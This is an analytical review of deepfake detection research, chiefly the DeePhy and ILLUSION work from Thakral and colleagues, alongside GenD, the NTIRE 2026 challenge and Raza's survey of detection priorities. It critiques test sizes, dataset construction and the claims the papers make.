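| Network | Detection | Attribution | Sequence | Sequence after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-FWA | 83.33% | 79.13% | 81.20% | 83.44% |
| Capsule | 88.88% | 92.84% | 79.69% | 75.16% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 90.74% | 93.56% | 81.48% | 83.27% |
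| Swin | 87.03% | 93.06% | 83.50% | 83.72% |
| MobileViT | 90.74% | 91.18% | 82.94% | 86.85% |
| DeePhyNet | 93.33% | 96.93% | 90.93% | 90.79% |

A random guess at the sequence would now be right 3.1% of the time. Capsule's sequence score is 17 points higher than in 2022, although there are more sequences to choose from. The group had changed the test since then, training on 70% of the data instead of half and scoring whole videos instead of frames.

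DeePhyNet's lead on the sequence task is real but partly depends on the voting rule. A fifth of the fakes is about 1,800 videos, so a gap of seven or eight points is far too large for chance. However, the other networks label ten frames, and a label counts only if at least five frames agree on it. When the group lowered this threshold to three, one of the transformers rose from 82.94% to 87.08%, which cuts DeePhyNet's lead over it from eight points to less than four. (The paper calls this network ViT, but 82.94% is MobileViT's score in the main results.)

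DeePhyNet's sequence accuracy averages 98.40% after one swap, 95.02% after two and 84.90% after three. Thakral and colleagues don't report which step of a three-swap sequence the network gets wrong, so it is unclear how often it finds traces of the first generator and how often it infers the first step from the limited set of three-swap sequences in the dataset.

The lead in detection is much less certain. The paper doesn't state how many videos were in that test, but there were probably 34 fakes and 20 real ones. Every other network's overall score is a multiple of 1/54, from 36/54 for Xception to 49/54 for ConvNeXt V2 and MobileViT, and nearly all of their scores on the fakes are multiples of 1/34. Twenty is also the expected fifth of the 100 real videos.

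On 54 videos, DeePhyNet's 93.33% would amount to one or two more correct answers than ConvNeXt V2's 49. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for 49 out of 54 runs from about 80% to 96%. DeePhyNet's score isn't a multiple of 1/54, so the group may have tested it on a slightly different set. DeePhyNet caught practically every fake but labelled about one in five real videos fake, twice ConvNeXt V2's rate.

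Compression reduces DeePhyNet's sequence accuracy far more, from 90.93% on the original files to 64.54% at c23 and 12.41% at c40. Shrinking the images from 224 to 128 pixels a side lowers it to 62.08%, and moderate blurring to 53.57%. Social media platforms compress uploaded videos, so the score on the original files is a poor measure of how well DeePhyNet could trace a fake found online. Training on compressed copies might help, as training on 360p video did for Capsule in DF-Platter, but Thakral and colleagues don't report trying it.

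### Can repeated swaps hide a fake?

In 2022, the group suggested that people could confuse detectors by repeatedly swapping the face in a deepfake, but the later results don't show this. DeePhyNet's accuracy at telling real from fake was 93.33% for fakes swapped once, 92.38% for two swaps and 93.42% for three. If these tests were as small as the one with 54 videos seems to have been, the differences amount to less than one video. However, recovering the order of the swaps does get harder with each additional swap.

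Thakral and colleagues conclude that current models do not effectively separate real from fake faces in "complex deepfake phylogeny settings". Their comparison with other networks used only fakes made with one swap, so it can't support a conclusion about faces swapped several times.

One version of the 2022 suggestion remains open because the group never trained a detector on single swaps alone and then tested it on triple swaps. A detector built from an ordinary dataset would face this situation. The group trained and tested DeePhyNet separately for each number of swaps, and in 2022 it trained the detectors on all three kinds of fake together. Even against a detector trained only on single swaps, extra swaps may not help a fake evade detection, because the final generator leaves its own traces on the face.

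### Later work on the order of edits

Two months before DeePhy appeared, *Detecting and Recovering Sequential DeepFake Manipulation* (Shao, Wu and Liu, 2022) introduced a similar dataset of faces edited several times in a row. Networks tested on it have to name the altered features in order, such as the eyes and then the lips, whereas networks tested on DeePhy have to identify the generators.

Later edits can disturb the traces of earlier ones, so the network described in *Texture, Shape, Order, and Relation Matter* (2024) predicts the edits in reverse order. DeePhyNet can't do this because it treats each complete sequence as a single label.

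The closest successor to DeePhy is *Modelship Attribution* by Tan, Zhang and Zhou (2025), who say they are the first to model this problem systematically. They used three programs to replace the nose, eyes, mouth and eyebrows of a face over four stages, and trained a network to identify the program used at each stage. One of the programs, StyleMapGAN, redraws the whole image even when changing only one feature, which covers up the fingerprints of earlier programs. The network recovered the full order for 76.01% of images when it could also use versions from intermediate stages, and for 64.48% when it had only the final image, which is usually all an investigator has.

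Hoi, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, also found that detecting edits was easier than recovering their order, this time with edits made by real diffusion models. They made one to four changes to each face, such as a new lip colour or an added hat, and asked networks to list the changes in order. Their own network recognised every unedited face. It listed the changes correctly for 93% of faces with one edit, 77% with two, 50% with three and 24.5% with four. Strong JPEG compression cut its average accuracy over all images, including the unedited ones, from 67% to 40%.

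## ILLUSION and the test of unfamiliar deepfakes

Outside the laboratory, a detector will often face deepfakes from generators it wasn't trained on. To test DeePhyNet under this condition, Thakral and colleagues trained it on single swaps from one of DeePhyV2's four generators and tested it on the other three. Its accuracy was 84.04% after training on FaceShifter, 80.13% after FSGAN, 68.28% after Roop and 66.35% after FaceSwap.

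These scores are hard to judge because the group doesn't report the share of fakes in the tests. In DeePhyNet's ordinary detection test, about 63% of the videos seem to have been fake. With the same share here, the two lowest scores would be only three to five points better than labeling everything fake. If the group instead kept all the test-set fakes from the three generators, labeling everything fake would score close to 90%, higher than all four scores.

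FaceShifter and FSGAN worked better as training data. Thakral and colleagues think this is because both are GANs, so training a detector on one prepares it for fakes made by the other. But Roop is probably a GAN too, and training on it helped much less.

The group also trained DeePhyNet on single swaps from all four generators and tested it on other datasets. On Celeb-DFv2, its AUC was 0.892, below the 0.931 that had been reached by SBI, a 2022 method that makes its own training fakes by blending altered copies of a real face. On DF-Platter's Set C, DeePhyNet led with 0.876, ahead of Capsule's 0.81. However, DeePhyNet's training data included all three generators used in Set C, while Capsule had trained on Set A, which has no FaceSwap fakes. When both networks trained and tested on Set A, DeePhyNet's lead was smaller, with 0.84 against Capsule's 0.83.

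Compression can also make a deepfake unfamiliar. In *Low-Quality Deepfake Detection via Unseen Artifacts*, Chhabra, Thakral and Mittal (2024), working with Vatsa and Singh, addressed this problem with a network that learns a "visibility matrix". The matrix pushes the network to use traces too faint for people to see, so that it can cope when compression destroys some of the information. They report 97.14% accuracy on FaceForensics++ and an AUC of 0.7445 on Celeb-DF. These are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the change of dataset affected performance.

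### What ILLUSION contains

The group's broadest dataset is ILLUSION. Thakral, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) report that it contains 1,376,371 samples and covers 28 generators and 26 languages.

| Set | Contents | Real | Fake | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | people talking, with swapped faces, cloned voices or both | 1,032 | 688,000 | training and testing |
| B | wholly generated images, videos, music and faces | 138,708 | 523,222 | training and testing |
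| C | Midjourney and ArtGuru images, plus 24 social-media videos | 0 | 21,024 | testing |
| D | audio and video clips in 26 languages | 1,700 | 2,685 | testing |

Set A is built around 200 people, mostly from an existing video collection called CelebV-Text. They are divided by sex and four bands of skin tone into eight groups of 25, and faces and voices are transferred only within a group. Six programs swap the faces and seven clone the voices. The table's count of 1,032 real videos apparently includes each clip at three compression levels, since it is exactly three times 344. That is the total of the 200 people's clips and 144 more that the researchers added to reduce the imbalance. The fake videos are probably counted the same way.

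For Set B, the group used captions from existing collections as prompts. It gave the 118,287 captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to each of four image generators and used the original photographs as the real examples. It made videos and music in a similar way, and added 8,200 faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist.

The paper names only 27 programs that generate content: 13 for Set A, 12 for Set B and two for Set C. The 28th seems to be Audalign, which lines up sound with picture. In the datasheet published with the paper, Thakral and colleagues count audio synchronization among Set A's 14 models. Some of the other programs are closely related. For example, SDXL-Turbo is a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, and Zeroscope is built on ModelScope.

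The datasheet also leaves the terms of use unclear. It lists a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, but it restricts access to academic institutions. The researchers also state there that they collected no data themselves, although the paper's appendix describes scraping 25 YouTube videos to fill a gap in one of the eight groups.

Thakral and colleagues cite ILLUSION's average BRISQUE score of 38.04 as evidence of quality, since it is better than DF-Platter's 43.25. The better average is due to the wholly generated media in Set B, which score 29.40. Set A, the part most like DF-Platter, scores 48.69, which is worse than DF-Platter's score.

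### From face swaps to generated scenes

The main experiment trains detectors on Set A, Set B or both, then tests them on each. The table gives the percentage of frames and images that three detectors labelled correctly. F3Net, which looks for traces of forgery in an image's frequencies, is new to the group's benchmarks.

| Detector | Trained on A, tested on A | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A | Trained on B, tested on B | Trained on both, tested on A | Trained on both, tested on B |
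|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-FWA | 98.4% | 42.8% | 49.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| F3Net | 85.1% | 46.8% | 49.8% | 98.1% | 88.1% | 95.6% |
| Xception | 85.1% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 97.7% | 88.1% | 97.2% |

The group also tested MesoInception, but its published scores are inconsistent. On Set A, its reported accuracy is 99.9% on fakes and 88.2% on real frames, so its overall accuracy cannot be 50.5%, as reported.

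About half the test items are fake, so guessing would score around 50%. Thakral and colleagues conclude that detectors may learn the traces of particular generation methods instead of features that deepfakes share. They call the cross-test results random, but when DSP-FWA was trained on Set B and tested on Set A, it labelled 99.9% of both real and fake frames as real.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar generator, because Sets A and B differ in many other ways. Set A shows people's faces, while Set B shows mostly general scenes. A face swap alters part of a real frame, whereas Set B's generators make the whole picture. The real examples also come from different collections. DSP-FWA is a particularly poor choice for this test, since it is designed to detect traces of a pasted face, which a generated landscape doesn't contain.

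A better test would train a detector on fakes from five of the six face-swap programs and test it on fakes from the sixth. The group could also have reported how detectors trained on Set A did on Set B's synthetic faces alone, but the paper includes neither result.

The audio tests have the same problem, because Set A contains speech and Set B contains music. Here too, some results are far from random. After training on music, a detector called AASIST had an AUC of 0.805 on voices, well above chance. Another, Conformer, had an AUC of 0.119, far below chance, because it usually rated real voices as more likely to be fake than cloned ones.

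The idea that each generator leaves its own traces has better support. When the group trained DSP-FWA to identify the generator, it was right for 98.7% of Set A's visual fakes and 99.8% of Set B's videos. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the three video generators, ModelScope, puts a Shutterstock watermark on its videos, and a network could recognise them from the watermark alone.

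### How real the "real-world" sets are

Thakral and colleagues made 21,000 of Set C's 21,024 items themselves, by giving COCO captions to Midjourney and ArtGuru, though they describe the set as closely resembling deepfakes made for mass misinformation campaigns. The other 24 items are videos from social media. They hardly affect the score, since even at ten frames each they would make up about 1% of the test.

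Set C also has no real images, so accuracy on it is the share of items that a detector labels fake. MesoInception, trained on Set A, reached 99.1% because, as the group acknowledges, it labels nearly everything fake.

DSP-FWA flagged 21.4% of Set C after training on Set A and 72.7% after training on Set B. The more plausible of Thakral and colleagues' two explanations is that Set C, like Set B, consists mostly of images generated from text. In one passage, they instead attribute the gap to the difference between synthetic and real-world training data, but Set B's fakes are wholly synthetic.

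Set C is the paper's best test of unfamiliar generators because it uses different generators from Set B but keeps the subject matter much the same, with most of the prompts in both taken from COCO captions. DSP-FWA detected 99.5% of Set B's fakes and 72.7% of Set C's. F3Net and Xception fell by similar amounts, to 71.7% and 72.5%. All three had wrongly flagged under 4% of the real items in Set B, so they probably didn't get these scores just by flagging everything. Missing more than a quarter of the fakes is a serious weakness, but the drop is far smaller than the collapse between Sets A and B.

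The lack of real images also undermines the group's noise test. Thakral and colleagues report that damaging Set C's images made detection much worse. But when DSP-FWA was trained on Set A, its score rose from 21.4% to 59.2% under the milder of two levels of Gaussian noise. The noise probably made the detector more likely to call any image fake, which raises the score when every image is fake.

Set D has both real and fake clips, so its results are more informative. For its larger part, D.1, the group trained four audio detectors on Sets A and B together. Conformer had the best AUC, 0.488, which is slightly worse than chance. This result can't be attributed to language alone, because the detectors had trained on English speech and generated music and were then tested on web clips with different recording conditions and probably different generators. English clips from the same sources would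 have helped to separate the effect of language from these other differences.

The other part, D.2, has 225 videos in four classes: fake sound, fake picture, both fake, and neither fake. MRDF, a detector that uses sound and picture together, got between 9% and 31% right in each class. Random labels would do better, whether the task was to choose among the four classes or only between real and fake. Scores this low may mean that the cues the detector relied on were misleading for these videos, but an error in the labels or scoring is also possible.

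### Whether ILLUSION makes better training data

In their conclusion, Thakral and colleagues write that detectors trained on ILLUSION outperform those trained on existing datasets on unseen generators and real-world forgeries. None of the paper's tables, including those in the appendix, has results for a detector trained on an earlier dataset, and the datasheet contains no experiments. The claim may be true, but the group has published no evidence for it in either document.

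In the appendix's compression tests, DSP-FWA had an AUC of 0.874 on heavily compressed (c40) clips from Set A after training on uncompressed clips, and 0.930 after training on moderately compressed (c23) ones. Training on c23 clips barely reduced its performance on uncompressed clips. Training on c40 clips gave the best results on c40 clips but cut accuracy on uncompressed ones from 98.4% to 77.6%.

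### GenD and the NTIRE challenge

The detectors in ILLUSION's visual benchmark date from 2017 to 2020. A newer one, GenD, is much better at detecting unfamiliar face deepfakes. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues describe it in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025). They made three versions, based on OpenAI's CLIP and on Meta's Perception Encoder and DINOv3, which are large networks already trained on a wide range of images. In each, they train only a small classifier and the settings that rescale and shift the numbers passing between layers. That is about 0.03% of the network, so it keeps most of what it learned in its earlier training.

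GenD turns each face into a list of 1,024 numbers and scales the list to length 1, so that every face becomes a point on a sphere. Training then minimises

L = L_classify + α · L_align + β · L_uniform

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second is the average squared distance between two faces with the same label, so it pulls real faces together and fakes together. The third is log E[exp(−2d²)], where d is the distance between two faces chosen at random and E is the average over such pairs. It falls as the faces spread out, which keeps the network from crowding them all into one small region. For the CLIP version, α is 0.1 and β is 0.5.

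Yermakov and colleagues trained GenD on FaceForensics++, which has four kinds of fake from 2019, and tested it on 14 other sets of videos. GenD's three versions had average AUCs of 0.912 to 0.916, compared with 0.884 and 0.885 for two other recent detectors. On Celeb-DFv2, GenD scored 0.925 to 0.950, above DeePhyNet's 0.892. On Celeb-DF++, a 2025 dataset with 22 generators, it scored 0.835 to 0.895.

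These results weaken the group's pessimism, at least for faces. When the subject matter stays roughly the same, a detector trained on old generators can recognise fakes from many newer ones. But GenD scored lowest, 0.777 to 0.794, on DeepSpeak v2.0, another dataset from 2025, so unfamiliar fakes remain a problem. None of the 14 test sets comes from Vatsa's group, and none includes wholly generated scenes like those in ILLUSION's Set B.

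Yermakov and colleagues also found that the choice of real examples matters. They compared 20 training sets in which each fake was made from one of the real videos with 20 in which none was, keeping the numbers of videos the same. Detectors trained on the matched pairs did better on other datasets and overfitted more slowly. When both videos show the same person and background, a detector has to learn to recognize the forgery itself. In ILLUSION's Set B, most real and generated items share only a caption, so a detector can learn many differences unrelated to forgery.

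The NTIRE 2026 challenge tested detectors on damaged images and drew 337 participants, with 57 submissions to the final leaderboard (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*). The public test had 1,000 face images, half of them fake, with damage such as noise, blur, compression and a faint, enlarged copy of the image laid over the original. A private test added another generator and two more kinds of damage.

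The winning team reached an AUC of 0.9218 on the public test and 0.9168 on the private one. All seven teams with scores on both tests did worse on the private one, and the seventh-placed team fell from 0.8418 to 0.7620. The best entries generally combined large pretrained networks with training on damaged images, and many averaged several models. Pretraining alone was not enough, as the lowest-ranked team in the results table left its DINOv3 network unchanged, trained only a simple classifier on top, and scored 0.5999.

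The challenge suggests that a detector can still work on poor-quality images if it has been trained for them. It is weaker evidence about how well detectors handle unfamiliar generators, because FaceSwap appeared in both the training and test images and teams could also train on any public dataset.

### Whether researchers prepared for the right deepfakes

In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) argues that the main obstacle to protecting people is which problems researchers choose, more than how capable the models are. Raza sorted 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they address. Of the 389 that address a specific threat, 276 (71.0%) deal with face swaps and talking-head videos of public figures, and 111 with audio. Only one deals mainly with sexual images that people make of their peers, one with fakes spread through messaging apps, and none with live calls.

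Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided one of the major elections of 2024, but deepfakes did increasing harm in other areas. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Criminals used cloned voices to defraud families, and an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake.

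The exact percentages are uncertain. Raza classified the papers by keyword without checking a sample by hand, and the search missed much of the work published at security conferences. Raza accepts that one quiet election year doesn't prove the next will be quiet, but argues that a possible future harm doesn't justify neglecting larger present ones.

Most of the IIT Jodhpur work concerns face-swap video, so it largely fits Raza's pattern. ILLUSION adds cloned voices and more languages, but its speech consists of recorded clips, while a scam call requires a decision within seconds over a poor phone line.

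Four audio detectors did no better than chance on the web clips in Set D.1, which complicates Raza's claim that the models' ability is not the main obstacle. Raza could reply that they failed because so few researchers build detectors for such conditions. ILLUSION doesn't show whether this is the reason, because the group didn't train any of the four on multilingual speech from the web.
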